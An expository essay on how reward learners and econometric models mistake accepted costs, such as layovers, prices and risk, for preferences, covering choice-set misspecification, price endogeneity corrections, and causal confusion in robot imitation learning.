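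A designer who finds a positive weight on layovers may wonder whether a hidden benefit could explain it. Economists often check their results by adding the features they have and seeing how far a coefficient moves. A popular version of this check calculates how strong the omitted variables would have to be, relative to the observed ones, to bring the coefficient to zero. *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* (Masten and Poirier, 2022) shows that this can make a result look more robust than it is. In a study of social capital and the rise of the Nazi party, omitted variables would have to be 32 times as strong as the observed ones to bring the coefficient to zero, but omitted variables only 0.586 times as strong could reverse its sign.

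The coefficient can change sign without passing through zero because the equation behind the check can have up to three solutions for the same strength of omitted variables. Masten and Poirier prove that omitted variables as strong as the observed ones could always reverse the sign, unless researchers also limit how large the bias can be. So a weight on layovers that barely changes as the designer adds features is weak evidence that people like layovers.

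### A cost and a benefit that always come together

An obvious remedy is to give the assistant the fares. On the traveller's usual route this is not enough, because the savings and the hours are perfectly correlated, so her bookings fix only the value of the package:

w_saving + 2 × w_layover = 0.4

w_saving is the weight on each $100 saved, and w_layover is the weight on each hour of layover. All pairs of weights that satisfy the equation predict her choices equally well.

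| How the weights arise | Per $100 saved | Per layover hour |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller's true reward | 1 | −0.3 |
| Assuming that layovers do not matter | 0.4 | 0 |
| Smallest sum of squares | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Smallest sum of absolute values | 0 | 0.2 |

The assistant's choice among these depends on a technical detail that its designer may never have connected with travel. Many learning programs are designed to favor small weights, often measured by the sum of their squares, because large weights tend to fit noise in the data. The smallest weights by this measure are in the same ratio as the amounts in the package, which contains one unit of saving and two of waiting. If w_saving is k, then w_layover is 2k, so k + 4k = 0.4 and k = 0.08. The layover gets the larger positive weight simply because its numbers are larger. A program with no explicit preference for small weights reaches the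 same result if it starts both weights at zero and adjusts them in small steps, since every booking changes them in the ratio of one to two.

Changing the units changes the size of the weights but not their sign. If the designer first rescales both features to have the same spread, as is common, each gets half the credit for the package. In the original units, the weights are 0.2 per $100 saved and 0.1 per hour of layover. A preference for using few features is worse, since it can give all the credit to the layover.

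Imperfect correlation is less of a problem in principle. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) considers a reward for written answers that is a weighted average of two correlated qualities, such as truthfulness and instruction-following. The best-fitting reward still has the correct weights. But if the two qualities always rose and fell together by the same amount, every weighting would predict the same choices. When the correlation is nearly perfect, finding the correct weights can take a lot of data. In a least-squares fit with two features whose correlation is 0.99, estimating each weight takes about 50 times as many observations as it would for uncorrelated features, at the same precision.

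Robots that learn from a few demonstrations have a similar problem. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone who shows a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee, keeping it away from a laptop but paying little attention to how close it comes to her. The robot learns misleading weights for the features she neglected, and accidental correlations can lead it to put weight on features irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple. Merker and colleagues start the weights on irrelevant features near zero, which is reasonable for the apple. For the traveller's layover, a weight of zero would be better than +0.16 but still wrong, because she minds waiting.

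### Flights she could not have booked

When the savings and hours are perfectly correlated, the traveller's bookings do not favour the wrong weights over the right ones, but they can if the assistant is mistaken about which options the traveller had.

Suppose the assistant sees both fares and layovers, but wrongly believes that a $300 nonstop was also available on her usual route. That flight had always sold out before she looked. By her true weights it would be worth 2, and she would book it 61% of the time if she could. The assistant sees that she never books it. A weight of −1 on each $100 saved and +0.7 on each layover hour explains her choices much better. These weights give the three real flights their true scores of 0, 0.4 and 0.8, but they give the sold-out nonstop −2, so she would book it less than 3% of the time. After ten bookings, her record is about 9,000 times as probable under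 the false weights as under the true ones.

The assistant now infers that she enjoys waiting and dislikes saving money, so both weights have the wrong sign. More bookings make this worse. Unless something else restrains the weights, the best fit keeps moving in the same direction without limit, because only an infinitely bad nonstop flight would fully explain why she never takes one.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies errors of this kind. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered a cheaper pack with more peanuts concludes that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

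Freedman and colleagues then simulated such mistakes in four 20-by-20 grid worlds, each with some lava and a goal in one corner. A simulated human chose the best path available to her, and a robot inferred her reward from that path and its assumption about which paths she could have taken. They measured the robot's regret, the true reward it lost compared with a robot that knew the human's real options. They ran 24 trials for each kind of mistake.

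| Was the best path open to the human? | The options the robot assumed | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of her real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | All her real options and some false ones | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some real options and some false ones | −0.001 |
| No | All her real options and some false ones | 0.228 |
| No | Some real options and some false ones | 2.059 |

A negative figure means the mistake happened to help. The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, so most mistakes made no difference to what the robot did. The average in the last row is large because of a few disasters, the worst of which had a regret of 24.7.

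The disasters occurred because the robot assumed that the human had picked nearly the best of her options. If every other path the robot considers is better than the one she took, it learns the reverse of what she wants. In one case the human had two poor paths and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot believed that she could have taken shorter paths with less lava, so it inferred positive weights on both lava and path length, although both true weights were negative.

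Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming a large set of options, because the human's choice is then less likely to be the worst in the set. This may reduce the average damage, but the learner can still get the sign of a weight wrong. The traveller's assistant included in its assumed set every flight she could book and only one she could not, yet it got both signs wrong. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, a robot whose only error was to assume too many options correctly inferred that the human disliked lava but wrongly inferred that she liked long paths.

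The researchers drew most of the option sets at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic, so the figures don't show how often such errors happen in practice. They also tested a mistake that people might plausibly make. The human considered only paths that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed she had also considered one that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. This extra path led to a regret of 0.666.

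### What the traveller did not know

An assistant with a perfect list of flights can still misread a traveller's choice if the traveller did not have the same information. In an essay on the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who travels to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew this would conclude that they wanted something else, such as a walk. Similarly, someone who takes an ineffective drug may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference.

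If the traveller did not know about a cheaper or quicker flight, the arithmetic is the same as for the sold-out nonstop. The $300 nonstop might have been for sale, but on a page of search results she never opened. The assistant would then be right that the airline offered the flight but wrong to assume she had considered it.

The traveller may also fail to foresee a cost, and the record will then look as if she accepted it. Suppose two flights have the same fare. One has a two-hour layover, and the other has a nine-hour layover that the website wrongly lists as one hour. The traveller thinks the second flight is worth 0.3 more to her, so she books it 57% of the time. If a company pools the choices of many customers who share her tastes and see the same listing, its assistant will find that they choose seven extra hours of waiting slightly more than half the time. It will fit a weight of 0.3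 / 7, or about +0.04, to each hour of waiting.

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) developed a method for inferring mistaken beliefs of this kind. They assume that people act sensibly given what they believe their actions will do, even when those beliefs are false. The probability that a person takes an action is proportional to exp Q, where Q is the reward she expects from the action plus the value of what she expects to follow. Standard inverse reinforcement learning calculates Q from how the world actually works, whereas Reddy and colleagues calculate it from the person's beliefs, which they have to estimate first.

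To do so, they watch people carry out tasks whose rewards are already known and look for the beliefs that make the people's actions most probable. They can then use these beliefs to infer rewards in new tasks. For example, a colleague might ask the traveller to book the flight with the shortest wait. If she picks the nine-hour layover, the assistant can infer that she is misreading the website, because her goal is known. Several different tasks are better than one, because with only one, the method could explain anything she did as the result of a belief that every action leads to the best possible outcome.

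Reddy and colleagues tested whether a new method of estimating a user's beliefs about the controls helps to recover her rewards in a simulated world of 49 squares. The simulated user had mixed up the controls, so the button she thought moved her left might, for example, move her down. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to infer her rewards from her movements, but it learned them accurately once it used the beliefs estimated by the new method. A rival method that estimated beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than this two-step approach.

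They also ran a study in which 12 people played Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. Their actions made more sense if they believed that the game ran more slowly than it did. The researchers then built an assistant that used this inferred belief to estimate where a player expected each action to take the craft, and chose the action that would actually take it there. Each person played 45 rounds with the assistant and 45 without, in varying order. With the assistant, they landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less. Their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

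The study is good evidence that people can act on systematically false beliefs and that a program can infer those beliefs well enough to help them. It does not show that the method recovers people's rewards, because Reddy and colleagues tested that only on the simulated user. The method also needs tasks with known rewards, which is a serious restriction for a booking assistant. Reddy and colleagues say that it could in principle work without such tasks, but that learning the right beliefs then usually becomes too difficult.

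Collecting more data does not remove this kind of error. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) bounds the error in a reward learned from comparisons when the people comparing cannot observe everything and the learner reconstructs their beliefs imperfectly. One part of the bound halves when the number of comparisons quadruples. Another part is proportional to the error in the reconstructed beliefs and does not change with the number of comparisons.

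Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, reach a similar conclusion about the three standard models of how people's behaviour depends on their rewards. None of the models is robust to a wrong account of what actions lead to, or to a wrong discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. They find the discount factor result more surprising, because researchers often choose that factor somewhat arbitrarily.

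### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

Perfect data and a perfect account of the traveller's options and beliefs would still leave some uncertainty about her reward. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that a reward of zero for everything is always a candidate, because it makes every way of behaving equally good.

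Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the next best alternative by the largest margin. This rules out the zero reward but still misreads the traveller's preferences. On her usual menu, the $300 flight beats the next best by w_saving + 2 × w_layover. If each weight must lie between −1 and 1, this margin is largest when both are 1, so the chosen reward treats layovers as a benefit.

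*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a standard result that describes exactly how much uncertainty remains when people choose with some randomness, as the traveller does. We can assign every situation an arbitrary number, called a potential. If we add the present situation's potential to the reward for each action and subtract the discounted expected potential of the next situation, the new reward produces the same behaviour as the old one. No amount of data from that environment can distinguish the two rewards. For example, if we ignore discounting, a reward that gives the traveller five points for entering an airport and takes them away when she leaves does not change her bookings.

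An assistant can usually tolerate this kind of ambiguity because it mostly needs the reward to choose actions, and some changes to a reward leave the best behaviour the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out which changes these are.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat this ambiguity separately from faulty inferences caused by a wrong model of the person. The sold-out nonstop and the misleading website lead to faulty inferences of this kind, where the data favor a particular wrong answer and the assistant can become very confident in it.

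The ambiguity that matters for accepted costs arises when features have always occurred together, because credit can then be moved from one to another. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for rewards that are weighted sums, two sets of weights produce the same behaviour if and only if their difference lies in a direction that cannot be detected from the data. On the traveller's usual route, one such direction is to add 1 to the weight on each $100 saved and subtract 0.5 from the weight on each hour. This change turns the reward that values only layovers into her true reward, and the two rewards can rank flights differently only on other routes.

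Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that observing the same person in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. For the traveller, a second route could be different enough if waiting there saved her less money per hour. If she refused to wait four hours to save $50, that by itself would be evidence against the idea that she likes layovers.

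## Why have buyers appeared to like higher prices?

Price is the most familiar accepted cost. With few exceptions, buyers would be glad to get the same thing for less, so the weight on price, which economists call the price coefficient, should be negative. But when economists estimate it from real purchases, it is often too close to zero and sometimes positive, as if buyers preferred to pay more. *Tests for Price Endogeneity in Differentiated Product Models* (Kim and Petrin, 2013) lists studies that found this bias in the markets for medical scanners, cars, cable television, cereal, yogurt, ketchup, margarine and orange juice.

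The usual cause is a hidden benefit, as with the assistant that could see layovers but not fares. Better products tend to cost more, because quality is expensive to provide and people will pay for it. If a researcher's data leave out some of that quality, buyers who are paying for it appear to like the higher price itself.

### Hospitals and their scanners

In an early case, *The Welfare Analysis of Product Innovations with an Application to CT Scanners*, Trajtenberg (1985) tried to measure how much buyers had gained from improvements in CT scanners, which are X-ray machines that produce cross-sectional images of the body. He needed a price coefficient to convert the gains into dollars. For each model on sale, he had the price and three measures of quality: how long a scan took, how fine a detail it could show, and how long the computer needed to build the image.

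These three measures accounted for about 85% of the variation in price, so he could not reliably estimate separate weights for price and quality. For body scanners, he therefore replaced price with a residual price, the difference between a scanner's actual price and the price predicted from its measured attributes. A scanner with a high residual price looks like a bad deal. The coefficient on residual price was positive from 1976 to 1980, as if hospitals sought out bad deals, and turned negative only in 1981. For scanners that imaged only the head, the price coefficient was between −0.71 and −0.89 in all four years he could estimate.

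Trajtenberg's explanation begins with the quality he had not measured. His three attributes were partly stand-ins for how well a scanner really performed, and they left out other things that buyers cared about. But the hospitals had a similar problem. They could not tell from a specification sheet how good the images would be in daily use, or whether the manufacturer would still be in business to service the machine. He argues that they took an unexpectedly high price as a sign of quality. The estimated coefficient then combines two effects:

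estimated price coefficient = value of the quality that an extra dollar signals − harm of paying the dollar

This is the omitted-benefit formula again, with expected quality as the missing benefit.

If the hospitals could see the quality that the data left out, raising the price of a given scanner would have lost sales, and the positive coefficient appeared only because the data were incomplete. If they were judging quality by price, raising the price might have won sales. But even then, a hospital that had settled on a machine would have been happy to pay less for it. In either case, a purchasing assistant that noticed the positive coefficient and negotiated the price upwards would have served the hospital badly.

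Trajtenberg supports the signalling explanation by comparing the two types of scanner. Buyers should rely less on price as they get used to a product and its technology stabilises. Head scanners had been on sale since 1973 and were becoming simpler and cheaper. Body scanners made their biggest technical advances in their first couple of years and then improved more slowly. Their price coefficient gradually fell towards that of head scanners and turned negative in 1981. This pattern fits the explanation but is not decisive. Only four to eight head scanners were on sale in any of the years he estimated, too few for the more elaborate statistical model he used for body scanners, so some of the difference may come from using different models. Unmeasured quality may also have varied more among body scanners while they were changing fast.

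### Choosing how to watch television

In *A Control Function Approach to Endogeneity in Consumer Choice Models*, Petrin and Train (2009) explain the error more fully and give two ways to correct it. They studied how 11,810 American households in 172 local markets received television in 2001. Each household could use an antenna, take basic or extended cable, add premium channels such as HBO, or buy a satellite dish. About 45% chose basic or extended cable and 21% premium cable. An antenna cost nothing and satellite cost the same everywhere, so all the useful variation in price came from cable. The basic and extended package, for example, cost $16 a month in one market and $45 in another.

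Petrin and Train knew how many channels each cable company carried but not how good the programmes were, and their first choice model did not account for programme quality. In that model, the coefficient on each dollar of monthly price was −0.0202 for households earning under $25,000 a year. Each richer group had its own adjustment to this coefficient, which made it positive for the three highest income groups, 56% of the sample. Taken literally, this result means that a $10 price rise would have increased the odds that a household in the top group chose cable by about 11%.

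The model also gave the number of cable channels a negative weight, as if viewers preferred fewer. Economists estimate what people would pay for an attribute by dividing its weight by the weight on price, so the error in the price weight affected every valuation in the model. Households clearly liked having the option to buy pay-per-view programmes, which had a weight of 0.4315. For the poorest group, dividing this by 0.0202 values the option at $21 a month. For the middle group, whose price coefficient was +0.0044, the same calculation gives about −$98, which makes no sense for something people like.

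### Control functions

To correct the error, Petrin and Train used a *control function*, an extra term in the choice model that stands in for the missing quality. A simplified example shows how it works. Suppose a household loses 1 unit of value for every extra $10 a month and gains 3 for every step up in programme quality, which the researcher cannot see. The price in each town, in tens of dollars, is the cable company's cost plus the quality level, and cost and quality vary independently by the same amount. An extra $10 then comes with half a step of quality on average, and a model with price alone gives it a weight of about

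−1 + 3 × 0.5 = +0.5

Suppose the researcher learns the company's costs. She can subtract cost from price, and the remainder is quality. When she puts both price and this remainder into the model, price gets its correct weight of −1 and the remainder gets +3.

Real prices are messier, but the procedure is the same:

1. Predict the price in each market from the observed attributes of the service and at least one *instrument*, a variable that moves the price but has no other connection with how much people want the product. In the example, the instrument is cost.
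2. Subtract the predicted price from the actual price and keep the residual.
3. Fit the choice model with both the actual price and the residual in it.

A positive residual means that cable in this town costs more than its channels and the instrument predict, which suggests it has some quality the data don't record. Once the residual accounts for that quality, the price coefficient reflects only how people feel about paying.

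The instrument is essential because without one, the researcher would predict the price from attributes already in the choice model, and the residual would add no new information. Trajtenberg calculated his residual this way, so it still mixed the harm of paying with the appeal of unmeasured quality. As Petrin and Train note in *Omitted Product Attributes in Discrete Choice Models* (2003), he entered the residual in place of the price rather than alongside it, and had to get the true price coefficient from outside information.

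Large companies such as AT&T and Time Warner ran cable systems in many towns, so Petrin and Train used the average price a company charged in other towns as their instrument. They predicted the price in each town partly from this average, which should reflect the company's costs. The correction changed the price coefficients as follows.

| Household income | Share of sample | Uncorrected | With control function |
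|---|---|---|---|
| Under $25,000 | 19.6% | −0.020 | −0.100 |
| $25,000–49,999 | 24.5% | −0.005 | −0.085 |
| $50,000–74,999 | 24.4% | +0.004 | −0.075 |
| $75,000–99,999 | 17.4% | +0.007 | −0.073 |
| $100,000 and over | 14.1% | +0.011 | −0.069 |

Every group now dislikes paying, and richer households dislike it less, as expected. The weight on the number of channels also became positive but is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The residuals have positive weights of 0.083 for basic and extended cable and 0.093 for premium, which fits the idea that they stand for hidden quality. Petrin and Train call these weights significant, but each is slightly less than two standard errors from zero.

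The corrected model's estimate is much less precise. The standard error of the base price coefficient rose from 0.0047 to 0.0471, so the data are compatible with anything from a very slight dislike of paying to one about twice as strong as the estimate. Choosing the model with the smaller standard error would still have been a mistake, because the uncorrected model assumed that price had nothing to do with unmeasured quality. Petrin and Train argue that this assumption gave "a false sense of precision."

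The method also assumes that the residual captures everything that connects price with hidden quality. This is reasonable if companies charge their costs plus a fixed markup. But each of these markets had only one cable company, and a monopolist's markup depends on how much customers want the product, which makes the connection more complicated. Petrin and Train tried several more flexible versions of the control function and got very similar results.

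### Letting market shares reveal the missing quality

*Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium* (Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes, 1995) introduced the more widely used correction, which infers hidden quality from market shares. If a product sells better than its price and measured attributes can explain, it probably has unmeasured qualities that buyers value.

In the television study, this method gives each option in each market its own constant, a single number that covers everything the households there have in common, including the price, the channels and the quality of the programmes. The researcher adjusts the constants until the model reproduces the actual market shares:

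new constant = old constant + ln(actual share) − ln(predicted share)

For example, if 45% of a town's households have basic cable and the model predicts 30%, the constant goes up by ln(0.45/0.30), or about 0.41. Once all the shares match, the researcher regresses the constants on price and the observed attributes, using instruments to isolate the part of price unrelated to hidden quality.

When Petrin and Train applied this method to their data, the base price coefficient was −0.0922, compared with −0.1003 from the control function. The two methods also predicted similar responses to price. A 1% rise in the price of basic and extended cable would reduce its share by 0.97% under one method and 1.08% under the other.

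This agreement offers only limited reassurance, because both methods used the same households and the same kind of instruments. Petrin and Train also showed in 2003 that, in the most common version of the Berry-Levinsohn-Pakes method, the last step is equivalent to adding the price residual to the regression. The agreement suggests that the result does not depend on the details of the calculation, but a bad instrument would bias both estimates in much the same way.

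Berry and colleagues developed their method for the American car market, where the uncorrected price coefficient had the right sign but was too small. They had 2,217 observations, one for each car model in each year from 1971 to 1990. A simple logit model gave a coefficient of −0.089 per $1,000. For 1,494 of the observations, this implied that raising the price by 1% would reduce sales by less than 1%. A company in that position could earn more by charging more and building fewer cars, so it would probably have done so already. With instruments, the coefficient was −0.216, and the number of these implausible cases fell to 22. The weight on standard air conditioning also changed from slightly negative to clearly positive.

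### Can prices elsewhere serve as an instrument?

The corrections depend on the claim that prices in other towns reflect costs and not demand. Economists had already argued about this claim over breakfast cereal. Hausman (1997), in *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition*, used 137 weeks of supermarket sales in seven metropolitan areas to estimate how much shoppers gained from the introduction of Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios. He used a cereal's price in the other cities as an instrument for its price in one city. A rise in a manufacturer's costs should affect prices everywhere, while a local sales promotion should not, so any common movement in prices would come from costs.

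In a comment printed with the study, Timothy Bresnahan objected that demand can also change everywhere at once. A national advertising campaign or a fad may make shoppers in every city want a cereal more, and if shops respond by raising its price, the price in Boston will rise along with demand in Chicago. Hausman's second defence was that supermarkets set their prices in advance and do not adjust them to each week's demand. Bresnahan replied that this would help only if shops could not foresee the changes in demand, and a shop usually knows about a big advertising campaign beforehand.

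He also worked out that if national changes in demand contaminate the instrument, they push the price coefficient upwards, towards zero. So his objection casts doubt on how strongly buyers dislike higher prices, but gives little reason to think a coefficient that is negative after the correction should be positive.

The television study fits this analysis. Petrin and Train repeated their estimates using the average characteristics of each area's population as instruments instead of prices from other towns. Two similar households may face different prices because one has richer neighbours, and the neighbours' incomes should not affect what either household wants from its television. The estimated dislike of price became stronger, as expected if the original instrument had been slightly contaminated. The new instruments may also be flawed, since a cable company might offer better programmes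 in richer areas.

### Pay for dangerous work

The accepted cost can also be something a worker puts up with for pay. Adam Smith argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that wages vary with the hardship and unpleasantness of the work. A roofer who would rather not risk a fall accepts the risk for higher pay, so the extra pay for risky jobs ought to show how much workers mind danger.

A researcher might estimate this premium by comparing wages in dangerous and safe jobs, but she cannot fully measure workers' ability. People with valuable skills can earn high pay, and they may use some of that advantage to get safer and more comfortable work. Safe jobs then go disproportionately to people who would be well paid anywhere.

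Suppose that an extra annual death per 10,000 workers raises the pay a given worker could get by $2,000, and that each step of unmeasured skill is worth $10,000. If workers in jobs with this extra risk are on average 0.3 steps less skilled, the researcher will find

$2,000 − 0.3 × $10,000 = −$1,000

People appear to give up $1,000 a year to be in more danger. If the difference in skill were only 0.1 steps, she would find a premium of $1,000, which has the right sign but is half the true figure.

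One remedy is to follow the same people as they change jobs, which controls for skill that stays constant but doesn't help if the change of job reflects a change in skill. When a roofer becomes a site manager, his pay rises and his risk falls, so the comparison again makes it look as if employers pay people to accept safety. Even a correct estimate of the extra pay for risk may understate how much most people dislike danger, because those who mind it least are the most likely to take dangerous jobs.

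### An assistant without an economist's suspicions

Economists noticed these errors because they had firm expectations about price before they saw any data. Petrin and Train rejected their uncorrected model because it implied that most households liked paying more. Berry and colleagues' price coefficient had the expected sign, but they knew enough about how companies set prices to see that something was wrong.

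The designer of a booking assistant can make the same check on fares, and would be suspicious if the assistant gave higher fares a positive weight, as if the traveller enjoyed spending money. Layovers are harder to check because some travellers do like them. A system that learns from raw text or video may rely on thousands of unnamed features that it constructed itself. If one of these has a positive weight, the designer has no expectation to compare it with.

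Even for price, checking the sign is not enough. The poorest households in the television study had a negative price coefficient before the correction, but it was only a fifth the size of the corrected one. An assistant using the uncorrected weights would have valued the pay-per-view option at $21 a month for them and bought it for $15. With the corrected weights, the option was worth about $6.

The data can also make costs look worse than they are. Petrin and Train point out that people who love theatre or outdoor recreation may choose to live near it. Those who travel furthest are then often the least enthusiastic, and a researcher who ignores this will overestimate how much travel time puts people off. Advertising could bias the price coefficient in either direction, since a company may raise its price during a campaign or cut it as part of a sale.

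Kim and Petrin offer a test that does not require knowing the correct sign of the price coefficient. They calculate the price residual as in the control function, add it to the choice model and check whether it helps to explain what people chose. The residual should not help if price is unrelated to any missing quality. In data on cable and satellite television it did help, which is evidence that price was related to missing quality. An assistant's designer could in principle use the same test on layovers or any other measurable feature, but she would first have to suspect that feature, then find something that predicts it without affecting what the traveller wants.

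## What does a robot learn from being shown or corrected?

An economist who suspects that a price coefficient is biased can look for an instrumental variable, but a robot in someone's kitchen may have only a few demonstrations, or a single push on its arm, to learn from. How the robot treats an accepted cost then depends on whether it copies what the person did or tries to infer what she values.

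### Copying and valuing

*Behavioural cloning* trains a model to predict what a person would do in each situation, and the machine then takes the predicted action. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) explains that the usual aim is to resemble the demonstrator's behaviour rather than to match the reward she obtained.

A cloner copies the traveller's choices without putting a weight on layovers or anything else. She takes different flights on her usual route and waits 2.5 hours on average. A cloner trained on enough of her bookings would choose each flight about as often as she does, so her average wait would stay at about 2.5 hours. It repeats the accepted cost at the demonstrated rate, but it has no weight that would lead it to seek longer layovers.

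An assistant that infers a reward and maximises it can exceed that rate. On the usual route, it would book the four-hour layover every time, whether it had learned the traveller's true weights or a liking for layovers. The higher rate therefore isn't evidence that it learned the wrong reward. A mistaken liking for layovers would show only on routes where a longer wait doesn't save her enough money to justify it.

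Engineers take the risk of inferring rewards because a reward can apply to situations that nobody demonstrated. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, describe a person who pushes a robot closer to one table. If the robot learns a reward from the push, it will also move closer to a second table.

### The brake light

A cloner can also misidentify why a person acted. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a hypothetical car that learns to drive from images recorded while a human drives. If the images show a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, the car can match the recordings well by braking when the light is on. It then drives badly on the road, because the light comes on only once the car is already braking. A car trained with the dashboard covered has to rely on what is in front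 of it, such as a pedestrian, and it drives well.

*Causal confusion* occurs when a learner relies on a feature that accompanies the real reason for a behaviour but isn't the reason itself. The error appears after a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it is used in. It doesn't show in the recordings of driving, because a human does the braking in them.

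De Haan and colleagues produced the effect in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the learner's input. Learners with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as learners without it, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves better but scored worse when they played.

In the proposed fix, the designer first trains a single model that can act on any subset of the features. Then she tries different subsets, either by letting the model act and recording its total score, or by asking the expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions. In the two control tasks, a few tens of trial runs were enough to find the true causes. Asking the expert did not work in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested the fix only in fairly simple, synthetic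 settings.

Later researchers found remedies for particular cases. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) dealt only with learners that repeat the previous action, so it could train them without trial runs. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, varied the starting state to find features the learner should ignore. *GABRIL* (2025) used records of where people were looking.

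The problem still occurs in real robots. In a test described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book was stacked on top. In the demonstrations, each motion had appeared more often with one background colour, and the colour misled the robot. Rebalancing the demonstrations raised its success rate to 84%.

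Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, review this work and conclude that causal confusion is still a hazard, because nobody has shown that a fix for one case works in another. They also describe a new case, in which a small add-on model learns from a human operator's interventions how to adjust a robot's actions. If the add-on receives the robot's planned action as input, it learns to cancel that action and has to learn the whole task from scratch. Guo and colleagues removed that input. With two hours of human data, the success rate at plugging in a connector rose from 10% to 53.3%.

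The confused car brakes at the wrong times, but it doesn't try to turn the brake light on. A system whose reward gave the light a positive weight would have a reason to.

### Matching the demonstrator's features

In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues combined Abbeel and Ng's idea of matching the expert's average features with a rule like the one that gives the traveller's choice probabilities. Each possible path has a probability proportional to exp(w · Φ), where Φ lists the path's feature totals and w the weights. The logarithm of a demonstration's probability is then

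w · Φ(demonstration) − ln(sum of exp(w · Φ) over all possible paths)

The derivative of the fit with respect to one feature's weight is that feature's total in the demonstration minus the average total that the model predicts. Fitting therefore raises the weight when the demonstrator shows more of the feature than the model predicts, and lowers it when she shows less. It stops when the two totals match.

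The sign of a cost's weight therefore depends on whether the demonstrator bore more or less of the cost than one would expect from her other preferences, so the alternatives matter. Suppose an airline adds a fourth flight to the traveller's usual route, with a four-hour layover and a saving of only $100. The flight is worth −0.2 to her, and she books it 15% of the time. Across all her bookings, she now saves $122 and waits 2.74 hours on average.

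A learner that starts with zero weight on both savings and waiting predicts that she will pick flights at random and wait 2.5 hours on average. She waits longer than that, so the learner's first step gives waiting a positive weight. But a reward that values only savings must put a weight of 0.45 on each $100 to match her average saving, and it then predicts an average wait of 2.92 hours. She waits less than that, so the best fit must give waiting a negative weight. With enough bookings, the learner arrives at the true weights of 1 for savings and −0.3 for waiting.

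The learner needs both the fares and the fourth flight to infer a negative weight on waiting. If it does not have the fares, the same bookings lead it to give waiting a weight of about +0.09 an hour. If the fourth flight is missing, a reward that values only savings predicts her waits exactly, so the bookings provide no evidence that the weight on waiting is below zero.

A robot arm can take infinitely many paths, so its designer has to choose which alternatives to compare with a demonstration. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) used 1,500 paths. They drew weights at random and had a planning program find a good path for each set of weights. They say this works well in practice but has no theoretical justification. To learn that someone dislikes long paths, the robot needs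 some alternatives that are longer without being better in any other way, like the fourth flight in the traveller example.

### What a push changes

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee over a laptop, and the laptop's owner pushes the arm aside. Many robots would give way and then return to the original path as soon as she let go. Losey and colleagues instead treat the push as evidence of what she wants. Their robot bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push and assumes that she prefers the bent path. It then updates the weight on each feature:

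new weight = old weight + α × (feature total on the bent path − feature total on the planned path)

The number α sets how fast the robot learns. This update is called the all-at-once update because one push can change every weight. It resembles the feature-matching step but uses the robot's own plan instead of the model's average prediction.

But a push rarely changes only one thing. Suppose this one increases the distance from the laptop by 0.4, lengthens the path by 0.1 and tilts the cup by 0.2, all on comparable scales. If α is 1 and the weights start at zero, they become +0.4, +0.1 and +0.2. The learned reward now increases with path length and cup tilt as well as with distance from the laptop. The owner accepted the longer path to protect her laptop, and the tilt was probably an accident, but the update raises the weights on both.

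If the robot starts with a weight of −0.5 on path length, the push raises it to −0.4. The sign is still right, but the robot has become more willing to take detours, and five more pushes like this would make the weight positive.

Losey and colleagues' method avoids one such mistake by design. The owner also accepts the effort of pushing the robot for the sake of her laptop. The reward in their model subtracts a fixed multiple of the squared effort, so the robot cannot conclude that she enjoys pushing. In their simulations, they also fixed the weight on path length. A designer can prevent the same mistake for any feature if she already knows that people dislike it and roughly how much.

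### Learning one feature at a time

To handle the other features, Losey and colleagues propose a restriction they first published in 2018. After each push, the robot updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. In the laptop example, it would learn about distance from the laptop and ignore the longer path and the tilt.

They first tried this with a simulated person who wanted the cup closer to the table but also tended to pull it towards her body. She had to correct the all-at-once robot during an average of 5.24 time steps, and the one-at-a-time robot during 3.56. When the simulated person made perfect corrections, the two robots behaved identically.

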